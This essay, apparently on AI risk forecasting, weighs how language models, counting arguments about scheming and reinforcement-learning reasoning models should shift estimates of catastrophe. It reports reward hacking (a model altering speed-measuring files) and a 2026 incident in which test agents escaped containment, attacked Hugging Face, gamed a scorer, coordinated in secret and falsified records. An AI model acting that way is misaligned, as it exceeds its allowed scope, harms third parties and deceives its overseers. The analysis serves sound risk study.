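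A critic objected that developers decide what gets penalised in training. If half the training examples reward considerate behaviour, an inconsiderate system loses as much reward as an ignorant one. Bensinger replied that a capable AI could want only to calculate digits of pi, see that it would do best by acting as its programmers wish, and earn the same reward as an AI with the intended goal. Rewards do select for good behaviour, but the disagreement is about which kind of system they select when several kinds would behave equally well.

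Someone else in the discussion made a related point about simplicity. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, and every extra bit halves a goal's probability. Without much knowledge of the world, a good goal might take 1,010 bits to describe and a bad one 1,000. With a lot of knowledge, they might take 30 and 20. The good goal has become far easier to describe, but so has the bad one, and the bad one is still favoured by the same factor:

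2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000

On this view, GPT-4's understanding of values is good news only if it shortens the description of good goals more than that of bad ones. The same participant thought that merely predicting text might be a goal with a particularly short description, which would be a point in favour of language models, but could not say whether that description was shorter than a deceptive goal's.

An AI's motives may not need to match ours closely for it to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers the fear that training will produce a messy set of strange drives that earn high rewards but lead to catastrophe when the AI becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. He takes this fear seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

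### Better or worse than what?

Yudkowsky calls the arrival of AI through deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque that developers can train a network to do something without knowing how it does it. He considers the possibility that language models will be at the centre of advanced AI a small update in favour of alignment success.

Yudkowsky made the small update mainly because he thinks designers might, with some ingenuity, make sentences in human language an indispensable part of an AI's thinking, which would let people read its plans. GPT-4's answers to moral questions had little to do with it. He doesn't want a language model's idea of moral discussion to govern a superintelligence. He would rather give it values such as corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and a preference for having little impact, which he says are missing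 from the training text because humans don't have them.

One critic replied that people do write about such concepts, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". That is fair as a point about the concepts, but text that discusses a value differs from text by people who live by it. If tuning works by selecting a human-like character, the shortage of corrigible characters could matter. Critics also object to the word "opaque", because developers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. But developers still don't understand most of what those numbers do.

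Whether Yudkowsky's two updates add up to good or bad news depends on where a person starts. Take someone who gave success odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, before they expected deep learning. They multiply the odds by 0.25 for deep learning and by 1.25 for language models:

(1/4) × 0.25 × 1.25 ≈ 0.078, or about 7 percent

Someone else also starts at 1 to 4, but in 2018, when they already expect general AI to come from deep learning. They have taken its opacity into account, so their factor for it is 1. They had been picturing game-playing agents with no knowledge of human values, and they multiply by 4 for language models:

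(1/4) × 1 × 4 = 1, or 50 percent

One of them has become much more pessimistic and the other much more optimistic, though both consider language models an improvement. Without the factor for language models, the pessimist would be at about 6 percent. The two people differ in their starting point and in how much they think language models help. To separate these differences, the table starts everyone at 20 percent.

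| Starting point | Language models help a little (1.25) | Language models help a lot (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Before expecting deep learning (0.25) | 7% | 20% |
| Already expecting deep learning (1) | 24% | 50% |

With the small factor, whether the estimate rises or falls depends only on the starting point. With the large one, a person who started before deep learning ends up with the same estimate they began with. Starting in 2018 and also applying the 0.25 would count the opacity of deep learning twice. Anyone who says that language models made catastrophe more likely should therefore say whether they are comparing them with game-playing agents or with a design that engineers understood.

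### Counting goals

The opacity of deep learning would matter less if good behaviour in training were a reliable sign of good goals. Many pessimists doubt that it is, partly because of a counting argument. Carlsmith set it out in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well until it is safe to stop. Since many more goals are compatible with scheming, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

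Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that an argument of the same form would prove that neural networks never learn anything. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all the examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

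Almost all of these functions give nonsense for the other questions. If training picked one at random, the network would have practically no chance of getting even half of those questions right. But networks do generalize to new questions, even though bad networks are possible. When researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new data, they found some that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Some of these were very close to the good network that ordinary training finds.

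Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. As with Pettigrew's political positions, the results depend on how we divide the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a chord drawn at random across a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's side depends on what "at random" means. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disk.

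Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the possible settings of the numbers inside a network, which training adjusts. Many different settings can produce the same function, especially a simple one. Suppose a million settings produce the correct rule for addition, while a thousand nonsense functions have ten settings each. Then 99 percent of the settings generalize correctly, although only about one function in a thousand does. Counting settings doesn't predict that networks will fail to learn, so the fact that they do learn refutes counting functions but not counting settings.

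Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added that developers can usually detect a network that has learned a nonsense rule by testing it on new examples, whereas a capable schemer would pass those tests whatever its goal. But he granted that deception takes extra computation, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think a system can't scheme. One reviewer had reluctantly given Belrose and Pope's essay a 9 for its central point, then cut the score to 1 after reading Byrnes.

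Carlsmith defends a looser version of his argument. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to think he probably ate Chinese food. If you then learn that he spent another day playing golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, you have learned that he likes golf, but not much about what he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the fact that training avoids nonsense functions doesn't by itself show that it avoids schemers. To show that, someone has to name a feature that training prefers and schemers lack.

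Belrose and Pope suggest a few reasons why training might not produce schemers. For example, trained networks tend to change their output only slightly when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That estimate is far too confident for the argument they give. Refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is nearly impossible, and they only briefly mention the evidence about what training tends to produce.

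*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a more moderate position. In the comments, its author considers all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these organisms would have legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still regards a count as weak evidence, and weaker the less it resembles the way people train AI. A commenter who defends counting estimates, with numbers he says he made up on the spot, that a randomly chosen superintelligent network has a negligible chance of being friendly, and that pretraining on human text raises the chance to perhaps 20 percent and later tuning to perhaps 50.

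This dispute matters for the language-model path because the commenter's count starts almost at zero, and nearly all of his final estimate comes from his beliefs about training. If training on human text strongly favours human-like motives, the huge number of other possible motives hardly matters. If training only teaches a system what people are like, the system's goals have to come from somewhere else, and the text gives much less protection.

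### The premises behind the likelihood ratios

People who disagree about how far language models should shift the odds of catastrophe usually disagree about one or more of these premises:

- **The alternative.** Language models look safer beside game-playing agents than beside a system whose designers understand how it works.
- **The use of non-agents.** Ord's options matter only if developers or governments take them before powerful agents are common.
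- **From judgement to motive.** Barnett's argument supports more than a modest update only if people can use a model's knowledge of human values to shape what a more powerful system wants.
- **Behaviour as evidence.** Good conduct in training favours good motives only to the extent that bad motives would have produced worse conduct.
- **The source of ability.** Training on human text offers less protection if later systems get most of their abilities in some other way. Byrnes, who considers pretraining safer than reinforcement learning, wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that many of the reasons for feeling good about current language models were becoming less applicable.
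- **The boundaries of the path.** An estimate that includes the commercial race and the help that models could give to bioterrorists will be higher than one that covers only the systems' own motives.

Choosing a factor for each premise and multiplying them all together would be wrong, because some of the premises are not independent. If human text gives a model human-like motives, that would explain why it behaves well both in training and in unfamiliar situations. Someone who doubles the odds of success for each observation multiplies them by four, although the second observation may add little to the first.

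## Does the update survive the return of reinforcement learning and agents?

Most of the reassuring evidence about language models comes from the assistants of 2022 to 2024, which got nearly all their abilities from human text. That evidence applies to a later system only if developers still train it in the same way, or if it keeps whatever the old training put into the network. Write S for the claim that the first dangerously powerful AI will still have the features that made the early assistants manageable, and C for catastrophe. Then

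P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S)

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 if those features persist and 0.3 if they don't. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named person or work.) Someone who gives persistence a probability of 0.9 gets an overall probability of catastrophe of 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.075. Someone who gives persistence a probability of 0.3 gets 0.015 + 0.21 = 0.225, which is three times as high, even though the two agree about how safe the assistants are and how dangerous a different kind of AI would be.

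They should also react differently to further good news about assistants. If new tests lower the 0.05 to 0.01, the first person's estimate falls by about half, from 0.075 to 0.039, while the second person's estimate falls only from 0.225 to 0.213. The second person would learn more from evidence about whether the features will persist.

A training method can persist while its effects fade. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that developers will keep pretraining on human text. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that the good features survive the rest of the training, and if they don't, only a 0.1 chance. Then

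P(S) = (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.45

and the probability of catastrophe is about 0.19. Someone who asked only whether companies would keep pretraining might have used 0.7 for P(S), and got 0.125.

### What changed after 2024

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord explained that developers give such models problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, let them write out long attempts, and reward the attempts that succeed. The earlier reinforcement learning had rewarded answers that people would rate highly. Rewarding correct results instead is much closer to how researchers trained the game-playing programs.

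Ord thinks companies made this change partly because larger pretraining runs had begun to disappoint them, though he says this is disputed. The new models could also work for longer without help, so developers began using them as agents and running many at once. The agents improved quickly. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" in October 2025 and had completely reversed his view two months later.

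Ord had become more hopeful in 2024 because language models knew about human values and weren't agents by default. A year later he still called these features "real gifts", but stressed that they came with the technology that turned out to be easiest to build, and that nobody had steered towards them for the sake of safety. He also said that his 2024 remarks had come at the "high water mark" of the favourable changes, some of which had since reversed. He said he wasn't sure whether the one in ten chance of AI catastrophe he had given in *The Precipice* had gone up or down.

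Ord's main worry about the new training was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers never intended. One company announced that a reasoning model had made some programs about a hundred times faster, but the gains turned out to be spurious. Ord thought the model had in some cases changed the files that measured the speed. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model showed it apparently solving a visual puzzle by insight, but Ord noticed in the published reasoning that it had found the answer on a news website halfway through. Both cases are minor, but in each the result misled the people who wanted it.

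Some of Ord's points about reinforcement learning suggest that the effects of pretraining could last. He notes that reinforcement learning has a poor record of transferring skills between tasks. DeepMind's early Atari system, for example, needed a separate agent for each of about fifty games. If training on mathematics and code is similarly narrow, it may leave a model's behavior elsewhere mostly unchanged. Ord has also argued that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from letting a model think productively for longer, and that answers of a fixed length improve less. So the pretrained network may still supply most of the ability. However, dangerously powerful AI would presumably do long tasks, where reinforcement learning has the most influence.

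By July 2026 Ord had added another unexpected advantage to his list. Reasoning models work through problems in human language, so developers can read much of their reasoning. This is close to the possibility that led Yudkowsky to update slightly towards alignment success. Ord wants developers to refuse to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, even if such models would be more capable. He also warned that a scheming model that helped to design its successor could pass on its own aims, in which case the feature that persisted would be a hidden goal.

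### Would a new method inherit anything?

Steven Byrnes gives persistence a much lower probability, because he thinks dangerous AI will come from a different, more brain-like method. He argues that today's language models are not AGI and that their success on knowledge tests hides large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long projects alone. He expects a system that learns a model of the world, learns to estimate how good each outcome is, and uses both to plan. It would keep learning after release.

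According to Byrnes, the human cortex learns largely from scratch, while evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately supply all our motives, including the kind ones. In a brain-like AI, a reward function written by programmers would take the place of those circuits, so the AI could read everything people have written without acquiring their motives. Byrnes thinks too few people study how to write such a function. He thinks power-seeking becomes likely, though not inevitable, in a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner that cares about the consequences of its actions.

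Someone who agrees with Byrnes should set P(S) close to zero, so their estimate of risk will be close to P(C | not S), however friendly chatbots are. Chatbot misbehaviour also shouldn't change their estimate much, unless reinforcement learning caused it, because the system Byrnes expects would be trained that way too. His case depends on language models stopping short of AGI, and the gap he emphasizes, in long independent projects, has been narrowing. This is some evidence against him, though the gap could narrow for a long time without closing.

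Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how soon a new method might arrive. He is answering people who say that language models can never become AGI and conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. His figures fit a simple version of it, in which a is the number of years since the last breakthrough of a given size:

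P(next breakthrough within t years) = t / (a + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so a is 9, which gives a 25 percent chance of an equally large advance within three years. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. People who think language models will be enough expect AGI on a similar timescale, so Alexander thinks there is no reason to relax even if AGI needs a new paradigm.

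The same rule gives a rough probability that today's paradigm will still be in place when powerful AI arrives. In the table, "persistence" means that the paradigm survives, and the risks are the earlier values of 0.05 and 0.3.

| Years until dangerously powerful AI | Chance of no advance as large as the transformer | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
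| 20 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

So the later someone expects powerful AI, the less reassurance they should take from today's assistants. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, which would put persistence at about 0.43. The table leaves out anything people might do with the extra years to make AI safer, so it doesn't show that late arrival is more dangerous overall.

The estimate from Lindy's Law also depends on which breakthroughs we count. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with chain of thought in 2024. If we count that as a breakthrough of the relevant size, a is 2, and there is a 25 percent chance of another within eight months. Alexander presumably regards it as a smaller step than the transformer, but the law includes no way to measure the size of a step.

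His comparison of AI methods to an evolutionary tree is more useful here than the dates. He asks how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and language models will be. If AGI descends from systems pretrained on human text, it would probably inherit human concepts. If the last common ancestor is deep learning itself, AGI would inherit the opacity that worries Yudkowsky and might have to learn about human values some other way.

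Alexander also expects a new paradigm to start at about the level of capability where language models stop improving. He argues that companies won't risk an unfamiliar method while the current one keeps improving, and that when it stops they will already have the computing power to scale up a replacement. He offers this as a reason to forecast AI progress by extending current trends. It is less reassuring about safety, because a new kind of system could match the best language models before anyone had checked whether the reasons for reassurance about language models applied to it.

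### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week later. According to its technical report, published in August, the agents were undergoing routine tests of hacking ability, for which the company had switched off some safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

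Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

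The investigators also found that agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked failing their tasks to get information for the group. Others learned to falsify parts of their records because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

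Nothing in these findings suggests that the models meant to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that they were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. The apparent lack of malice is reassuring, but it also means that agents can attack a company without intending harm.

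Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This matters because the episode would tell us little about what the agents were disposed to do if weak security fully explained it. The agents' training history supports the researchers' view. OpenAI's report describes training runs in May in which agents faced tasks they couldn't complete as intended, looked for forbidden ways round the obstacle, and began leaving messages for one another. The research model was in training during this period. If such behaviour sometimes earned a reward, reinforcement learning would have strengthened it.

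Nobody has publicly established that it did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour of this kind can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle this because the earlier incidents in training were outside the scope of their inquiry. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact what they published. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts the research model at about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, the research model's larger part in the attack may have had more to do with how OpenAI trained it than with its size.

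The conditions of the test limit what the incident can show about ordinary use. The tasks were to hack software, some had no legitimate solution, and the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products were off. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were a small minority. Most of the rest may never have found the messages, though. At the height of the attack, the great majority of the agents using the message board were taking part.

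### One bit of reassurance

Developers also publish their own safety assessments of new models. A low risk rating has some value, because the company knows more about the model than anyone else does, but the company also benefits from a low rating. A model can be low-risk because it has good motives, because it is too weak to do much damage, or because its safeguards work. Pessimists, like optimists, expect most models to be low-risk until AI becomes much more powerful, so a low rating is only weak evidence for optimism over pessimism.

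The coherence of the assistants' characters is better evidence. In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one participant argued that Claude Opus 3 had behaved as if it cared about human values in a surprisingly wide range of situations, including some far from its training. If good values were much harder to learn than abilities, as some had argued in 2022, the model's good conduct should have broken down more often. The participant added that hopes for good conduct had mostly held up as models went from about a hundred steps of reasoning to millions, and that the models hadn't started hiding their reasoning in code. The participant called the overall evidence "not a massive update" and put it at about one bit.

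One bit of evidence doubles the odds of the hypothesis it favours. The participant didn't say exactly which hypothesis that was, but persistence fits well, because much of the argument is that good behaviour had survived a change in training. Someone who began with even odds on persistence would then have odds of 2 to 1, and their probability of catastrophe would fall from 0.175 to about 0.13.

Others in the discussion thought even this was generous. One said it was already clear in 2022 that training on human feedback would seem to work for quite a long time, so its continued success was no surprise. That reply has the same weakness as other claims about what people would have predicted, and the commenter conceded they had not written down their expectations for each level of ability. Another pointed out that the optimists kept citing an old model. Newer models more often seem to detect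 when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. Others listed failures such as an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and Gemini 3's persistent denials that the year could be 2025.

The most useful reply was that the reassuring behaviour had all occurred under human supervision, and that models do learn to game their rewards when supervision is weaker. The first participant disagreed, saying that models game their rewards only in ways that aren't too inhuman and are fairly familiar from human text. The July incident tested both claims, since the agents worked for days with little supervision. They gamed their reward and discussed it in English.

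### What each picture would have led people to expect

The older agent picture deserves credit for predicting the central fact about the incident. Well before 2020, its defenders warned in print that a system trained to maximize a score would look for ways to get the score without doing what its designers wanted. They also expected such a system to acquire whatever access would help and to avoid being caught, and the agents at OpenAI did all of these things.

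But the picture also included a lasting goal that the agent would protect from its makers. As far as the investigators could tell, the July agents were trying to pass a test. Their findings don't show the agents trying to preserve themselves beyond the test or to gain power for a later purpose. A pessimist can say that such aims would appear only in a more capable system. If so, the incident supports the claim about means but isn't evidence for or against the claim about lasting goals.

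The simplest persona account, on which tuning gives a model the character of a conscientious assistant, predicted these agents' behavior badly. Such an assistant might be tempted by an impossible task, but it shouldn't join an attack on another company after recognizing that the attack is out of scope. A defender can say that reinforcement learning had selected a different character, perhaps a competitor who never gives up. That is possible, but the added flexibility lowers the account's prior, as it did with the rates of emergent misalignment. The defender also has to explain why these agents seem to have been single-minded about the score, when models trained on insecure code became villainous about almost everything. This last point is weak because the investigators weren't testing for general villainy.

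The persona account did better at explaining the agents' manner. One agent reacted to the discovery of the messages with "OH MY GOD!" The agents formed teams, assigned work to one another and developed rules for stopping each other's actions. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. People in groups also organize themselves and sometimes dissent, so one would expect similar behavior from a network that learned from human writing.

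Neither picture predicted the cooperation. The classic scenario had one powerful agent, and the persona account concerns the character of one assistant. A system that wanted only its own score would not risk that score for strangers' benefit unless it expected to gain from what they learned. Agents trained in the same way might cooperate because they want the same thing or because they have cooperative characters, and the incident doesn't show which explanation is right.

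To put rough numbers on this, suppose the agent picture gave a probability of 0.6 to cheating this serious by 2026, and the persona account gave it 0.2. Suppose also that, given such cheating, the agent picture gave a probability of 0.3 to human-like reasoning with no aim beyond the test, and the persona account gave it 0.6. The two likelihoods are then

agent picture: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

persona account: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

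Even odds would move to 1.5 to 1 in favour of the agent picture. The shift is modest for such a dramatic event because one part of the evidence favours that picture and the other counts against it.

A combined view fits the evidence better than either view alone. On this view, pretraining gives a model human concepts and a human manner, and reinforcement learning then adds a strong drive to succeed at the task. If each of the two parts of the evidence had a probability of 0.6 on this view, its likelihood would be 0.36. People had described the view before the incident, so it wasn't invented afterwards to fit the evidence. In the 2025 interview, Ord and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that reinforcement learning was bringing reward hacking back to language models. Wiblin added that it had considerably raised the odds of an early warning shot, meaning a failure serious enough that everyone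 would have to acknowledge it. Neither described hundreds of agents working together, so their prediction was general.

The combined view also suggests that persistence has to be judged one feature at a time. The agents could still tell that the attack was outside their task, so they had kept the understanding that Barnett had emphasized in GPT-4, but in those 700 cases it didn't control what they did. Someone who had reached odds of 2 to 1 on persistence because assistants kept their characters might think this behaviour half as probable if the good features had persisted as if they hadn't. That would return them to even odds and their probability of catastrophe to 0.175.

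## What does the miss say about forecasters and about surprises still to come?

Hundreds of agents working together to attack a company surprised people on every side of the AI risk debate, as language models had a few years earlier. Repeated surprises might mean that some forecasters have poor judgement, or that everyone who forecasts AI is working from an incomplete list of possibilities. Either conclusion would be about people and not about AI, but it could still change how much probability someone gives to what those people say. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named person or work.)

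### When a track record matters

A failed forecast can count against a claim, as Marx's prediction about living standards did. It can also count against the forecaster's judgement, which weakens all their other claims, even those unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 10 percent and then hears an expert assert it. If the expert asserts such claims 80 percent of the time when they are true and 20 percent of the time when they are false, the listener's odds rise fourfold, which brings the probability to about 31 percent. If the expert's record implies that they assert false claims 60 percent of the time, the probability rises only to about 13 percent.

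Someone who can check the argument has no use for the record. If they can judge every premise and see that the conclusion follows, then

P(claim | argument and author) = P(claim | argument)

Readers who can check every step of an argument, as they can with Euclid's proofs, don't need to know the author's record. Few readers can check the whole case for AI risk this thoroughly. They can follow the step from having a goal to protecting it, but they probably have to rely on someone else's judgement about how training shapes motives, or about whether the author has left out a good objection. To that extent, the author's record matters to them.

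### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose to misaligned AI and could only hope to die with dignity. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought many people were accepting this because of who had said it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He doesn't dismiss the danger, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

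Two of his six examples are fairly clear misses. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement whose insights would produce a self-improving AI without much computing power. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's early arguments had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50 percent chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls holding then. He thinks Yudkowsky later relied too heavily on theorems about rational choice. Garfinkel had never seen Yudkowsky publicly take this record into account.

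Garfinkel calls the examples cherry-picked and says that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Choosing examples this way can greatly weaken them as evidence. Suppose an unreliable forecaster gets 60 percent of such predictions wrong and a reliable one gets 30 percent wrong. If someone picks six predictions at random and all six are wrong, the odds that the forecaster is unreliable rise by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If a critic instead searches fifty predictions for six wrong ones, the chance of finding them is above 99.9 percent for either forecaster, so finding them is almost no evidence of unreliability.

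Garfinkel later conceded that he had chosen the first examples that came to mind and hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about deference. He still thinks the examples suggest a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When one reader compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay, Garfinkel replied that few people that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it. Another reader pointed out that both of the clear misses come from the very start of Yudkowsky's career, which makes them weak evidence about his judgement twenty years later.

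Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the method. He said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people without one have never made a big claim. He also thinks Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he would defer to people mainly on which ideas deserve attention, and there he ranks Yudkowsky above almost everyone. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but said this is no reason to adopt his probabilities. The first person to take a theory seriously may be unusually perceptive, or may have become confident before the evidence justified it.

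Yudkowsky's record matters mainly in comparison with others' records, because anyone who stops deferring to him has to defer to someone else or to nobody. One commenter thought he was the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but then decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better. Hanson argued in 2008 that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of the debate fits the last decade better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Someone in another discussion gave the most credit to Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who in the 1990s forecast AGI within a few decades, but said that they too expected something unified and agentic.

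Ngo and another researcher, Rohin Shah, disagreed about how much exact probabilities matter. Ngo thought that a factor of two in someone's credences would rarely change a funding decision. Shah answered with the example of preventing pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone anyway, this work makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if the chance is 50 percent. (Shah had heard the 99.99 percent figure attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered view was nearer 95 percent.) Ngo would avoid the problem by deferring to whole worldviews. Each would have a share of influence, concentrated on the decisions that matter most under that worldview, so Yudkowsky's view might shape how new researchers are trained without taking all the money from pandemic prevention. Ngo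 admitted that nobody knows how such a negotiation between worldviews should work.

The language-model path isn't among Garfinkel's examples, and it would have added little to his case, because hardly anyone else in the debate had forecast it either. The miss is mainly a reason to trust all of the advisers less about how AI will develop, and about any outcome that depends on how it develops.

### Are there always theories that nobody has thought of?

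Philosophers of science have studied failures of imagination that whole communities share. Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, uses nineteenth-century theories of heredity as his main cases. Darwin, for example, thought that parts of the body shed tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's traits. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

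Stanford argues by induction from cases like this. Past scientists routinely failed to conceive of alternatives to their theories that their evidence supported well and that later scientists accepted. He concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position, so we should doubt even theories that have beaten every rival we can name.

Votsis, reviewing the book, explains that Stanford takes two older challenges seriously but considers this one more powerful. One older challenge is that most successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. The other is that any body of evidence fits more than one theory. Stanford's argument is about the theorists. It draws on real rival theories that people missed in the past, so it doesn't need invented rivals to current ones.

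Stanford's induction is most damaging to arguments by elimination. Someone who says AGI must come from reinforcement learning, because no other route seems workable, is assuming they have thought of every workable route. Someone who says an AI is safe because developers have fixed every problem they could think of is making the same assumption about problems.

But the language-model path is an imperfect example of what Stanford describes. Mahoney had conceived of its main ingredient by 1999, so not everyone in the field was in Darwin's position. The evidence in 2010 also may not have supported text prediction as well as it supported the rival routes to AGI. A forecaster who dismissed the idea then may have been able to imagine it working but had too little data to expect it to.

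AI also differs from heredity because people have to build it. Inheritance worked the same way before anyone understood it, but a new training method can't produce a leading system until an engineer has thought of it and, usually, a company has spent years scaling it up. A forecaster who follows the research closely should therefore seldom miss the method behind next year's leading system. The forecaster could more easily miss how that system will behave, since nobody had to think of agents leaving messages for one another before agents did it.

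Some philosophers reply to Stanford that parts of old theories often survive when the theories don't, and that we can trust those parts. Part of the older picture of AI risk also survived. Its warning that systems will find unintended ways to raise their scores still applied after the change from game-playing agents to language models, but its expectation about which systems would come first turned out to be wrong. It is harder to tell in advance which parts will survive. Those that don't depend on how a system is built are the most likely to, but defenders of the convergence argument already say that their premises are of this kind, and the induction can't show whether they are right.

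Like a larger entry for "other", Stanford's argument doesn't by itself make AI look more dangerous or less.

### Estimating the chance of something new

If people should expect to have missed something, they need to know how much probability to set aside for it. Statisticians have an estimate for a similar problem, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. After N observations, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly

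number of kinds seen exactly once / N

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of the species appear only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 12 percent. This is because each of those 12 butterflies is the only one of its species in the collection, so its species would be new to someone who had seen only the other 99.

One could list five successive leading approaches to AI: logical search, hand-written expert rules, statistical learning, deep reinforcement learning and language models. Each appears exactly once, so the estimate is 5/5 = 1. Taken literally, this means the next approach is certain to be new.

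Five observations are too few to justify believing this, and much of the result follows from the way of counting. A list of successive approaches gets a new entry only when the leading approach changes, so an approach that leads for twenty years counts once. An approach appears twice only if it regains the lead after losing it.

Other rules behave better with small samples. Imagine an urn that contains only a black ball of weight θ. A person who draws the black ball has found something new. They put it back, adding black weight α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. When they draw a coloured ball, they return it with another of the same colour. After T draws that have turned up k different colours, the probability of something new is

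(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Sandy Zabell showed in 1997 that, given an assumption about order, a rule of this form follows if the chance of something new depends only on T and k, and the chance of each known kind depends only on T and how often that kind has appeared. Augustus De Morgan had used the special case in which α is 0 and θ is 1 in the nineteenth century. After five observations, his rule gives a one in six chance of something new, even if all five were different.

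Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, treats these formulas as descriptions of a person's beliefs. Someone who can't name a future discovery can still bet that the third draw will match the first, or that the fourth will be new. Schipper identifies which preferences among such bets correspond to Zabell's rule, so α and θ can be inferred from a person's choices. He also shows that the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism.

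The next table applies the three methods to the history of AI, with different ways of counting.

| How someone counts | T | k | Seen once | Good–Turing | De Morgan | Zabell (α = 0.5, θ = 1) |
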